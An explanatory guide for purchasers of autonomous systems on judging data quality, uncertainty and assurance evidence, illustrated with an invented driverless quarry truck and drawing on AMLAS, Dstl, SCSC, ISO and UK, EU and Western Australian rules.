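# How autonomous systems manage data quality and uncertainty, and how a purchaser can judge the evidence

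## What do data quality and uncertainty mean in an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts for some period without a person directing each action. Examples include driverless mine trucks, robotaxis, uncrewed ships and some military aircraft. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide from the British government's defence laboratory, distinguishes such systems from highly automated ones by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. That ability is the reason for buying them, but it also makes their behaviour hard to vouch for in advance.

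An autonomous system depends on data for everything it does. Data quality is how fit those data are for their use, which depends on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Uncertainty is the extent to which an output may be wrong, and it can be expressed as the probability of a stated kind of error. Poor data raise uncertainty, but good data do not remove it, because software can draw a wrong conclusion from a perfect image.

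### A truck in a quarry

In this invented example, whose numbers are all illustrative, a quarry company wants to buy a driverless truck to carry stone from the working face to the crusher. Loaded, the truck weighs 90 tonnes and travels at up to 30 km/h, or about 8 metres a second. It carries a camera and a lidar, a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A satellite receiver supplies its position, which the software compares with a stored map of the site. A remote supervisor watches several trucks on screens and can order any of them to stop. Traffic on the dry road raises dust. Site rules ban people on foot from the haul road, but fitters, surveyors and the drivers of broken-down vehicles may still walk onto it, so the truck has to detect them.

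Here, "the company" means the purchaser, the organisation that buys or commissions the system and must decide whether to accept it. A project manager acts for the company. The supplier is the organisation that develops or delivers all or part of the system.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Data move through the truck in five steps: sensing, perception, prediction, decision and action. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of computer-controlled physical systems, instead uses layers for perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. However one divides the chain, uncertainty at one stage passes to the next.

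Sensing produces raw measurements. Thick dust reflects an autonomous truck's laser pulses before they reach a person on the other side of the cloud, so the scan shows the dust but not the person. The truck will then drive on even if every later step works as designed.

Perception turns measurements into objects with a type and a position. Suppose the lidar registers a fitter crouching in grey overalls, but the software labels him a boulder. The truck would then pass close to him without slowing down, as it does with boulders.

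Prediction estimates where each object will be in a few seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 14 centimetres between two scans a tenth of a second apart. If dust adds a 15-centimetre error to each measured position, the error is as large as the movement, and software that compares only those two scans can easily treat a person walking towards the road as standing still. Averaging over more scans helps but takes more time.

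Timing matters just as much at the decision step, where the planning software chooses a path and a speed. Dstl gives the example of a vehicle that decides to change direction three seconds after it has hit a tree. If an image arrives half a second late, the quarry truck will have travelled a further 4 metres towards the person.

Action means braking and steering, and the weak data here may be a value that nobody thinks of as sensor data. Khan and colleagues cite friction as a quantity that engineers know only approximately. If the planning software assumes that the truck can slow by 2 metres per second every second, it calculates a stopping distance of 17 metres from full speed. On a road that a water cart has just sprayed to keep the dust down, the true rate might be 1.5, and the truck would need 23 metres. It would then not stop in time for a person 20 metres ahead, although the software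 calculated that it would.

Overly cautious errors can also hurt people. If the software mistakes a dust cloud for a wall, the truck may brake hard on a blind bend with another truck behind it. Dstl points out that a stationary vehicle may be safe in a parking space but unsafe in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. The system therefore needs more than "when in doubt, stop" as its fallback, the planned response for when it can no longer trust normal operation.

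### Data that build, configure and feed the system

The truck depends on the data the supplier used to build it as well as the readings it receives while working. Its machine learning software derives its behaviour from training data, in this case thousands of labelled images of people in quarries, and the supplier checks the result on separate test data. Dstl's guide compares using one set for both purposes to giving a student the exam paper together with the answers. The guide also treats training data as a partial statement of requirements, because the software learns what a person looks like from the examples rather than from a rule written by an engineer. If no image shows anyone crouching, the requirement to detect crouching people is missing, and reading the written specification will not reveal the gap.

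Configuration data fit a general product to one place. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, takes this definition from air traffic control. The same air traffic software can serve different airspaces once someone has entered the local airways and reporting points. The truck's configuration data include the site map, the speed limits and other site rules, and thresholds such as the confidence level required for the software to treat an object as a person. If a supplier sold identical, well-tested trucks to fifty quarries, one could still drive at full speed over a new pedestrian crossing because nobody at that quarry had updated the map.

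The system also uses operational data, which are the images, scans, positions and radio messages it receives during work. In measurement science, *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) draws a similar distinction for classification software, which sorts inputs into categories. It separates measurement uncertainty in the training data, which shapes the model itself, from measurement uncertainty in new inputs. How far a defect spreads depends on which data it affects. A smeared lens affects one truck until someone wipes it, a map error affects every truck on the site, and a systematic labelling error in the training data reaches every customer who buys the model.

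### When data are good enough

SCSC lists 24 properties of data and observes that a hazard typically arises when data lose one of them. What counts as a loss depends on how the data are used. A truck position that is one second old is adequate for a dispatcher planning the next load, but at full speed it is 8 metres out, which is too far out for steering. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), an international standard, has a list that overlaps with SCSC's but adds characteristics that matter for training data, such as representativeness. The table gives the main characteristics from both lists in plain words, each with an example of a failure on the truck.

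| Characteristic | Meaning | A failure on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values are close to the true ones | Satellite signals bounce off the quarry wall and put the truck 3 metres from where it is |
| Completeness | Nothing is missing | The map lacks a new footpath across the haul road |
| Timeliness | Data are as recent as the use requires | The latest image shows a person on the verge who has since stepped out |
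| Consistency | Data follow one convention, for example for units | The map gives a limit of 20 km/h, which the software reads as 20 miles an hour |
| Integrity | Data are correct and unaltered | A memory fault changes a stored distance from 12 metres to 76 |
| Resolution | Data can show differences as small as the use requires | The software stores heights in half-metre steps, and a person lying down rounds to zero |
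| Availability | Data are there when someone needs them | The radio link drops as the supervisor sends a stop order |
| Traceability | Someone can link data to their source | Nobody knows which survey the map came from, or what else in it is out of date |
| Representativeness | Data reflect the conditions that the system will meet | All the training images date from summer days, and the truck works winter nights |

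SCSC names data errors or misuse of data as factors in accidents in which aircraft tried to take off from the wrong runway, ships ran aground and patients received excessive doses of radiation. It also describes a case in which a component on a high-speed data link between several safety-critical systems failed and began to transmit random noise. The receivers checked each message for errors, but the designers had planned for occasional errors, not constant noise, so several messages every second passed the checks by chance.

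Checks that correctly reject bad data can still leave a system with no data. In a 2020 hazard study, a team had covered the detection and rejection of bad data but had not considered what would happen if the system kept rejecting data for a long time. The truck could easily have the same gap. Its runtime monitor, a component that checks data or outputs during operation and triggers a response when a check fails, might correctly discard every dusty scan for ten seconds and leave the truck with no data.

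### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Statisticians divide uncertainty into random variation, called aleatoric uncertainty, and lack of knowledge, called epistemic uncertainty. Study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to remain however much one learns.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty precisely. For an input x with true answer Y, aleatoric uncertainty is Var(Y | x), the variance that remains in the true answer when the input is known, and all other uncertainty in the prediction is epistemic. The paper uses a die to show that whether an uncertainty counts as random depends on what one measures. Rolling a die is the usual example of pure chance, but someone who had measured its starting position and every rotation could in principle calculate the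 result.

In the quarry, let Y be 1 if there is a person behind the dust and 0 if there is not. Suppose that a certain faint lidar signal comes from a person 30% of the time. Given that signal, the variance of Y is p(1 − p) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and more training on lidar data will not lower it. Suppose a thermal camera is then added, and it registers a warm patch alongside 30% of these signals. If a person is present in 95% of the cases with a warm patch and 2% of the cases without one, the average remaining variance drops to about 0.03. So when a supplier describes the remaining error as irreducible, the project manager should ask which sensors that claim assumes.

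However, the two categories are a poor guide to where a problem started. Gruber and colleagues argue that missing data, measurement errors and changes between training and use do not always fit into one or the other. Someone who has to get a fault fixed therefore needs a classification by source.

### Three sources of uncertainty in a trained model

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) describes a classification of sources of uncertainty that Kläs and A. M. Vollmer had proposed. It applies to data-driven models, meaning software that learns its behaviour from a sample of data, and arranges the sources in layers, like an onion.

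The core is model fit, meaning the model's own limits, which cause errors even when the input is good. Developers estimate it from error rates on data that they did not use in training. The next layer is data quality, the additional uncertainty from applying the model to input obtained in poor conditions, such as bad light or low resolution. Later work, including *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), uses the clearer name "input quality". The outer layer is scope compliance, the likelihood that the model is currently working within its intended scope. Kläs gives the example of a traffic sign recognition model tested on German signs and then used in the United States. A model used only in Germany can also end up outside its scope when the signs change. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 signs in 2017 alone.

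A hypothetical example shows why the layers need separate treatment. Suppose the truck's software misses 1% of people in clear air and 8% in dust, and that dust makes up a tenth of the test data. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) calls it naïve to use such an overall rate as the estimate for every output, because the rate accounts only for model fit. In dust, the actual miss rate is nearly five times the overall rate. If the tests included no snow, the purchaser cannot use any of these figures to judge how well the software detects people in snow.

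The remedies differ too. If the model fits poorly, the supplier needs to revisit the training data or the choice of model. If the input is poor, the remedy may be to clean the lens, add another sensor or reduce speed. If the system is used outside its intended scope, it needs a way to detect this. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* suggests comparing the vehicle's satellite position with the boundaries of the intended area. This would detect a truck in the wrong quarry but miss other out-of-scope conditions, such as snow.

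The border between the two outer layers depends partly on how the supplier words the scope, so a purchaser should check that wording. If the stated scope includes dust, failing to detect a person in dust is a performance failure that the supplier has to measure and reduce. If the scope excludes dust, the same miss counts as use outside the intended conditions, and the quarry can run the truck only when there is no dust, such as after rain. The classification also covers only the trained model, so it leaves out problems such as an outdated map or a wrong assumption about the brakes.

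### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the truck

A system's operating limits are the equivalent of scope for the system as a whole. They are the conditions in which it is designed to work, such as place, weather, light, speed and traffic. Engineers often call them the operational design domain. A situation is one combination of conditions within the limits, such as dust at night, and testers should measure performance separately for each. A degraded state is a condition in which sensors, data or models perform worse than normal operation requires. Dstl warns against expecting a system designed for American interstates to perform well on British country roads. It wants the safety case to record the intended environment, along with ways of detecting use outside it.

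A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Assurance evidence consists of the test results, analyses, records and reviews offered to support that argument. Dstl wants it to include negative evidence from people who have tried to make the system misbehave, and suspects that anyone who has found none has not looked hard enough.

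The people who assess the truck's safety case face a different kind of uncertainty. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes "assurance uncertainty" from uncertainty in the environment, the observations and the technical system. Assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument and its evidence are complete and valid, and will remain so. A known gap of this kind is called an assurance deficit.

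A quarry company might be offered two trucks. In hundreds of staged crossings in dust, by day and by night, the first truck failed to detect 5% of the people. The second detected everyone, but over only two calm, damp weeks in May. The company knows a good deal about the first truck, including that it is not good enough in dust and needs better sensors or a lower speed. The second may be much better or much worse, and the company needs more evidence to find out which. A high confidence figure from the second truck's own software would not settle the question, because the assessor has to check that figure too.

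The purchaser therefore has to judge how often the truck's conclusions about the world will be wrong and how well that rate is known. The quarry company has to decide whether there is enough evidence that this truck, on this haul road, will keep people on foot safe even when its data are poor or its conclusions are wrong.

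## Who is responsible for the data and for the remaining uncertainty?

The quarry company has to judge the truck on evidence that mostly belongs to other firms. The truck's supplier holds the test results, the lidar's maker knows how its laser behaves in dust, and the quarry company knows where people walk. If no one brings this knowledge together, the truck can hit a person even when every firm has done its own job properly.

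### What each party knows and assumes

The lidar maker, a component supplier, controls the test data for one part, such as the distance at which the lidar detects a dark object in clear air. It has to assume that others will mount and clean the part correctly. It can accept the commercial risk that the part falls short of its data sheet, but it cannot judge the danger to a fitter in a quarry it has never seen.

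The truck supplier is the system integrator, the firm that combines the parts into a working machine. It controls the training data, the test data and the detection software. It makes assumptions about the site, such as how much dust there will be and how well the truck will brake on the road. It can decide that the design is good enough to sell, but it cannot judge whether missing 8% of people in dust is tolerable, because it does not know how often people walk on the road.

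In this quarry the company is both the purchaser and the operator, whereas some mines hire a contractor to run their trucks. The company controls the map, the site rules and the condition of the road, and it will probably assume that the truck does what the sales documents promise. Only the company can sensibly accept the remaining risk at this site, as far as the law allows, because it can lower the speed limit, fence off the road or leave the truck parked.

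An independent assessor sees the documents it receives and the results of any tests it runs. Unless it has the right to look for more, it must assume the documents are complete. Its job is to report how well the evidence supports the safety claims, not to accept risk on anyone's behalf. A regulator sees the plans and incident reports that the law entitles it to and assumes they are truthful. It can refuse or stop an operation, but the company remains responsible for the truck after the regulator approves it.

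The supply chain may also be longer than the company thinks. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) warns that AI supply chains are hard to map and that buyers need to evaluate concerns at every level. The truck supplier may have bought its person-detection software from a firm that built it on another firm's model, trained on city streets. The quarry company has no contract with either firm and may not know they exist.

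### Who does what at the quarry

*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015) is a close official model for the truck. This code of practice also covers quarries, and the state's regulator still publishes it. It distinguishes system builders, who design, supply and install the system, from system operators, who use and maintain it. The department accepts that sites will divide the work differently, as long as everyone involved agrees. The table gives one invented division for the quarry truck.

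| Task | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operating limits | The supplier proposes them and the company agrees them for its site | The assessor compares them with a year of conditions at the quarry |
| Survey the map | The company's surveyor | A driver compares the new map with the road before the truck uses it |
| Keep dust down | The company's road crew | The shift supervisor, against a written visibility limit |
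| Clean the lenses | The company's fitters, before each shift | The truck's own check for dirt, set by the supplier |
| Provide the radio network | The company | The company's auditor, against the supplier's requirements |
| Hold the test data | The supplier holds its own, and the company keeps a separate set from the quarry | The assessor takes samples from both |
| Approve updates | The supplier releases them and the quarry manager approves them for the site | The company's testers, on the new version |
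| Stop operation | The remote supervisor, or anyone on site by radio | The quarry manager, who alone may allow a restart |
| Accept the remaining risk | A named director of the company | The assessor reports whether the evidence supports the decision |

The radio row follows the code closely. Builders set requirements for equipment that the mine provides, such as radios, servers and positioning systems, and operators audit the equipment against those requirements. Otherwise, the supplier could test the truck's emergency stop on its own excellent network and the quarry could then run it on a poor one.

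Many people can stop the truck, but only one can allow it to start again, because a restart can kill someone who has walked up to see what is wrong. A needless stop on a quiet haul road usually wastes a few minutes. The department's list of risks that mines should consider includes remote restarting by someone who cannot properly see the situation.

### How nobody comes to check for dust

Suppose the table had no row for dust. The lidar maker states in its data sheet that the range is 120 metres in clear air and that dust will shorten it, but assumes the truck supplier will measure by how much. The supplier tests the truck in light dust, is satisfied, and writes in the manual that the truck is unsuitable for "heavy dust". It assumes the quarry will stop the trucks when the dust gets that heavy.

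The company reads in the same manual that the truck "continuously monitors its sensors" and concludes that the truck will stop itself, but this function detects only a lidar that has failed or has something stuck to it. The assessor finds dust listed under site procedures, which are outside its assignment, and does not consider it further.

On a dry, dusty afternoon, the truck's lidar first detects a surveyor at 12 metres, but the truck needs 17 metres to stop. Everyone has followed their own procedure, and each firm can point to a document that leaves the handling of dust to someone else.

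To close the gap, the parties need a limit that someone can measure and a person who has to act on it. They might agree that the supplier is responsible for detecting people when visibility is above 40 metres. Below that, the shift supervisor would slow the trucks to 15 km/h, and below 15 metres he would stop them. The company also needs a way to measure visibility, even if it is only a row of marker posts beside the road.

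When the road crew sprays the haul road to control dust, the truck needs more distance to stop than the supplier's software calculates, and the supplier cannot control the road. WorkSafe WA's code *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* includes haul road maintenance standards among the things a business that runs a mine has to define. So it helps to keep a list of assumptions that names who relies on each one and who could make it untrue. For the braking assumption, the list would name the driver of the water cart, who would then know to report when he sprays.

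### What official rules require

The Western Australian code is guidance, but courts may treat it as evidence of what people knew about a hazard. The general duty of care in it extends from the system's designers to the people who maintain it. Builders should tell operators about residual risk (the risk that remains after all protective measures), and operators should include this information in the site's safety plan. Operators should also ask for advice if anyone modifies the design or components after commissioning. A mine that introduces autonomous machines has to send the regulator a plan that includes a section on the system's limitations.

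The code has two weaknesses for a purchaser. First, it bases user acceptance on the builder's specifications, so a truck could pass even if those specifications don't cover dust. The department also wants tests against operational requirements, but the company has to write those itself. Second, an empty incident register is poor evidence that a truck detects people. Failing to stop on command is a reportable incident, although failing to start is not. But if a truck drives past a fitter without detecting him, and he does not notice either, there may be nothing to report.

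Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows how one legislature has divided similar duties, though it applies to roads and other public places and so probably does not cover a closed quarry road. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* explains that an "authorised self-driving entity" is legally responsible for the driving system and its continuing compliance. A person on board who may have to take over, the "user-in-charge", is not responsible for how the vehicle drives while the self-driving feature is on. If nobody has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator has its own duties.

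To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, "autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Under that definition, a supplier could hardly rely on a supervisor to brake in time if detection is weak.

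The government will judge safety against a statement of principles, which exists only as a draft. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles and expects vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Vehicles should adapt to road and weather conditions, drive themselves only within their design limits, and have a strategy for when they might exceed those limits. A manufacturer would thus have to show that its vehicle copes with fog or, if fog is outside the design limits, that the vehicle recognises it. If developers use data from human drivers, or compare a vehicle with them, the data should represent comparable places and circumstances.

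The consultation ran from 17 June to 9 September 2026, the National Law Review reports. The department now has to analyse the responses and Parliament has to approve the final text, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. techUK expects a further consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. The government aims to have the whole framework in place in 2027, so a fleet buyer who signs a contract before then needs terms that allow for changes in the law.

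The draft does not cover software updates, participation in accident investigations or the sharing of lessons from incidents. The department thinks these fit better in other parts of the framework, such as conditions attached to an authorisation. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object that the draft does not expressly address data collection or monitoring, which they consider crucial to safe operation. The Act gives the government powers to demand data, but these serve the regulator, and a fleet buyer should not count on them. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to vehicle data as one of insurers' main concerns, because a claim may depend on whether the system or a person was in control.

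The European Union's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 10 makes the provider responsible for ensuring that training, validation and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, keep the logs that they control and take responsibility for input data to the extent that they control it. A quarry that fitted a tinted cover over the camera would be responsible for the darker images. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Most road vehicles are exempt from these duties because separate approval rules cover them,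 so a truck buyer has to find out which product law applies.

Defence rules make the most detailed demands about evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is a directive to the ministry's own staff, who have to pass many of its demands on to suppliers. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, and the ministry intends to review it at least every two years. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. The responsible minister repeated this rule in a parliamentary answer, *Defence* (Pollard, 2025). Suppliers must show that they have suitable people, processes and experience. If they build on other firms' software, they must argue convincingly that it does not undermine confidence in the result.

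The ministry also requires a documented origin for all training and test data, including data it provided. Every model for real use must come with its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses a model, the person who owns the risk must be satisfied that this information is sufficient. If nobody can reduce doubts about the evidence to a tolerable level, the ministry must not adopt AI at all. The directive's cover note describes much of this as an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. Some have since appeared, and Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook that the ministry's AI centre published in 2026, with templates for "cards" that record the purpose, performance and limitations of a model or a whole system.

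These rules determine who must produce evidence but rarely how good the result must be. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examined 37 UK and EU documents on the assurance of AI in public services. The documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical safety target for vehicles, partly because early deployments will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met it. The quarry company will have to set its own limit on missed detections, and it needs someone who understands the numbers. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the defence requirements cannot have much effect at the point of purchase without technically capable buyers.

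### What the contract has to secure

Suppose a surveyor reports that the truck passed two metres from her without slowing down. To find out why, the company needs the lidar scans and camera images from those seconds, the list of objects the software detected, and the software version. If the truck overwrites its scans after a day, or if only the supplier's tools can open the files, the company will have to rely on the supplier's account. The contract should therefore specify what the truck records, how long it keeps the recordings, and a file format the company can read without the supplier's help.

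The company should also hear about failures elsewhere. If the supplier has fifty customers, most missed detections will happen at other quarries. The supplier can remove the customers' names and still report that the software has twice missed a person carrying a long pipe.

The right to test independently should let the company or its assessor stage crossings with dummies on the actual haul road, using the software version that will run there. They should see what the software detected as well as what the truck did, because a truck that stops in front of a dummy may have stopped for the dust cloud around it. The company should not share recordings of these tests with the supplier, who could train the software on them. The Ministry of Defence likewise wants a separate team to verify a model with data that the developers have not used.

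A supplier can meet a duty to disclose known limits with a sentence such as "performance may be reduced in adverse conditions", which gives the company nothing to act on. A useful disclosure would state that in 400 staged trials in dust, with visibility between 20 and 40 metres, the truck missed 20 of the 100 people who were crouching and 12 of the 300 who were walking. The company can then calculate that the miss rate was 8% overall, but 20% for crouching people and 4% for walkers. Because a fitter kneeling at work is therefore in more danger than someone walking, it can require fitters to have the truck stopped before they kneel beside the road.

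The supplier and the quarry need to tell each other about changes. The Department of Mines and Petroleum wants any change to the design or configuration to be approved beforehand, recorded, and reviewed afterwards. This has to include changes to parts from other firms. New lidar software that removes faint signals to prevent false alarms may also remove the signal of a person behind dust, and the truck supplier will only know about the new software if its contract with the lidar maker requires notice. The quarry has to tell the supplier when it moves a radio mast or opens a new road. The company can reasonably keep the old version until it has tested the new one, except perhaps when an update fixes an urgent security flaw.

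The contract should also cover the years after delivery. The Ministry of Defence advises its teams to consider access to data and algorithms as well as the finished models, and to settle who owns the data, the models and the tests. techUK's opinion piece *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* describes how, in February 2026, the US military faced losing an AI system that it used across its operations, and had neither an adequate substitute nor an independent way to evaluate the system's behaviour.

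All of this is easier to obtain before the company signs, while the supplier still wants the sale. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which develops and tries out a method for outside assessment, suggests that when resources are short, assurance may be most valuable early on. Experts who took part in the study also stressed that assessors need a continuing partnership with the developer, so the contract should oblige the supplier to answer the assessor's questions after delivery.

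### When the evidence is confidential

Suppliers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Thousands of labelled images are expensive to produce, and they may show identifiable workers or other customers' sites. A detailed list of failures could help a competitor, or someone who wanted to make the truck fail. Yet the company cannot responsibly accept a risk if it has no idea how large it is. CETaS (2024), a British research centre for security and technology, counts opaque supply chains and a lack of robust security testing among the risks of using outside suppliers for national security AI.

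The company needs the miss rate in each situation, the number of trials behind each rate, the supplier's definition of a miss, and the known failures. It has little use for the source code or the millions of numerical values inside the model, which are much of what the supplier most wants to protect, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A defence ministry that expects to maintain a system for decades, possibly without its original supplier, has better reason to insist on the algorithms and data as well.

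When a supplier will not hand over evidence, the usual compromise is to give access to the assessor alone. The assessor signs a confidentiality agreement, inspects the records on the supplier's premises and reports its findings to the company. The assessor has to be free to choose its own sample from the complete test log, because if the supplier picks the records, the assessor will see those from good days. It also has to be free to tell the company, with figures, about any weakness that matters at the quarry. If its report calls the evidence "satisfactory" but may not mention the miss rate in dust, the company will be no better informed than before. Who pays the assessor also matters, since an assessor that depends on the supplier for its next assignment may hesitate to report problems.

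Suitable assessors may be hard to find. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that both the supply of assurance services and the demand for them are limited. A cheaper arrangement is for the company to record its own staged crossings and have the supplier run the software on them while the assessor watches. The company gets a miss rate for its own road, and the supplier doesn't have to hand over its model. The supplier must not keep a copy of the recordings. The parties can also deposit the software and its documentation with a third party, which releases them to the company if the supplier closes.

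If a supplier still refuses to show anyone how often the truck misses people in dust, the company should plan as if the truck cannot detect people in dust at all. It should keep either people or the truck off the haul road whenever it is dusty.

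## Were the data used to build and configure the system good enough?

A supplier that does open its records will probably begin with a total, such as 41,500 labelled images of people in quarries. The company can't tell from this total whether any of the images shows a fitter kneeling in the dust at night. To find out, it has to start with what the truck must do safely, work out what data that requires, and then check what is missing.

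In AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning, data management is the third of six stages, after setting the safety requirements and before training the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method in detail, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a car that has to recognise stop signs.

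### From a safety requirement to a list of images

In the stop sign example, the engineers start with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many images its camera takes of each one and how much distance the car needs to brake. They conclude that the software must detect a sign in its correct place in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres.

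Next they list the conditions in which this must hold, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The data must then include images of every viable combination, of which there could be as many as 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 for one type of sign.

The quarry truck needs up to 23 metres to stop from full speed. The company and the supplier might therefore require it to detect anyone on the haul road from 30 metres away, by day and by night, whatever the person's clothing and posture. A shorter distance would be enough in thick dust, when the trucks drive slowly. The data need to cover each of these conditions, including images taken by headlight and images of people crouching.

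The supplier then collects and labels the images, logging its decisions, and compares the data with the requirements. It must justify any shortfall in writing. Paterson and colleagues give examples of such justifications. Their images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that British roads do not have. The team accepted that the images came from a different camera because its resolution was identical and its performance comparable. There were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones.

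A purchaser should question justifications like these. For example, if the supplier filmed from a pickup with the camera 1.5 metres above the ground, but the truck's camera is 4 metres up, a crouching person will look different in the truck's images even at the same resolution.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties. One is relevance, which is how well the data match the machine and the place where it will work. Hawkins and colleagues use the example of JAAD, an open data set of pedestrians with extensive labels and many poses but only a limited range of crossing types. A developer who uses it may have to explain why it suits the intended roads. The quarry company can check relevance by drawing 200 training images at random and asking the supplier where each was taken, with which camera and from what height. If 150 of them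 show city streets, the supplier needs to explain why they are relevant to a quarry.

Completeness is how fully the data cover the conditions in the requirements, including combinations of those conditions. It can be checked with a table showing the number of images for each combination.

Accuracy concerns whether measurements and labels are true, and it depends on clear rules. If a parked vehicle hides a surveyor's legs, one labeller may draw a box around the visible half and another around the whole person. For such cases, Hawkins and colleagues suggest recording a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road. To check accuracy, the company can have a second person label a random sample without seeing the first labels, then count the disagreements.

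Balance is how the data are distributed among classes and conditions. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had very high reported accuracy, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. They warn that results could be far worse for under-represented groups. Checking balance means counting images by every feature that matters, because the numbers of people and boulders could be equal even though nearly all the people are upright.

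Imbalance matters because training usually reduces the average error over all images. If 25 of the 41,500 images show people crouching in thick dust at night, they carry 0.06% of the weight in that average, so the software can get all 25 wrong and still score well.

These definitions leave open how to measure each property. One part of the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning defines such measures, and other parts cover data management, processes such as labelling, and oversight by an organisation's leadership. The company can cite a defined measure in its contract instead of asking for "accurate data", but it still has to set the thresholds itself.

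Suppliers from the car industry may organise their evidence under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an example for software that detects objects.

### What wrong labels do to the results

Hawkins and colleagues report a study by Krause and others that shows how much labels can affect a model's accuracy. Three retinal specialists labelled eye scans, first by majority vote and then by settling their disagreements case by case (adjudication). The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. An error rate of 10%, for example, would have fallen to 7%.

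Hawkins and colleagues do not say whether the new labels were used to train the model or only to score it. If they were used only for scoring, many of the model's apparent errors were really errors in the original labels. If they were used for training, better labels produced a better model. The 30% figure applies to eye scans and may be quite different for images of people in a quarry, but specialists labelled those scans from clear images, and labelling is harder when dust obscures the view.

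Wrong labels can also make software look better than it is. Suppose the truck's test images contain 100 crouching people, and the software misses 20 of them. The labeller, who looks at the same dusty images, overlooks 10 people, including 8 whom the software also missed. Only 90 people are then labelled, and the software missed 12 of them, so its miss rate appears to be 13% instead of 20%. The 2 people whom the software detected but the labeller overlooked will count as false alarms.

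A second labeller may not catch this, because they cannot see through the dust either. A better method is to stage some recordings with people at marked posts and write down who stood where. The labels then come from the exercise plan rather than from what anyone can see in the image.

### The empty cell

The following invented figures show how the supplier's 41,500 images might be distributed. Light dust means visibility of 40 to 100 metres, and thick dust means 15 to 40 metres. The trucks stop when visibility falls below 15 metres.

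| Conditions | Reflective jacket, upright | Reflective jacket, crouching | Grey overalls, upright | Grey overalls, crouching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 14,200 | 2,100 | 6,300 | 900 |
| Clear, night | 5,400 | 700 | 1,900 | 240 |
| Light dust, day | 4,100 | 520 | 1,600 | 210 |
| Light dust, night | 1,100 | 130 | 380 | 40 |
| Thick dust, day | 900 | 90 | 260 | 30 |
| Thick dust, night | 310 | 25 | 65 | **0** |

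The supplier could truthfully advertise 10,290 images taken at night, 1,680 in thick dust and 4,985 of people crouching, even though no image shows someone in grey overalls crouching in thick dust at night. A fitter repairing a broken-down vehicle might look like this.

More data of the same kind will probably not include the missing combination of conditions. Thick dust appears in 4.0% of the images, night in 24.8%, grey overalls in 28.7% and crouching in 12.0%. If these conditions occurred independently, about 14 images would show all four. There are none because people seldom crouch on a dusty road at night while someone is filming. Hawkins and colleagues point out that data meant to represent normal operation are unlikely to contain combinations of difficult conditions. Another year of ordinary recording could double the number of images without adding any that show all four conditions.

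Even the filled cells may contain many images of only a few people. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 25 images of one person in 2.5 seconds, so the company should also ask how many different people and occasions each cell includes.

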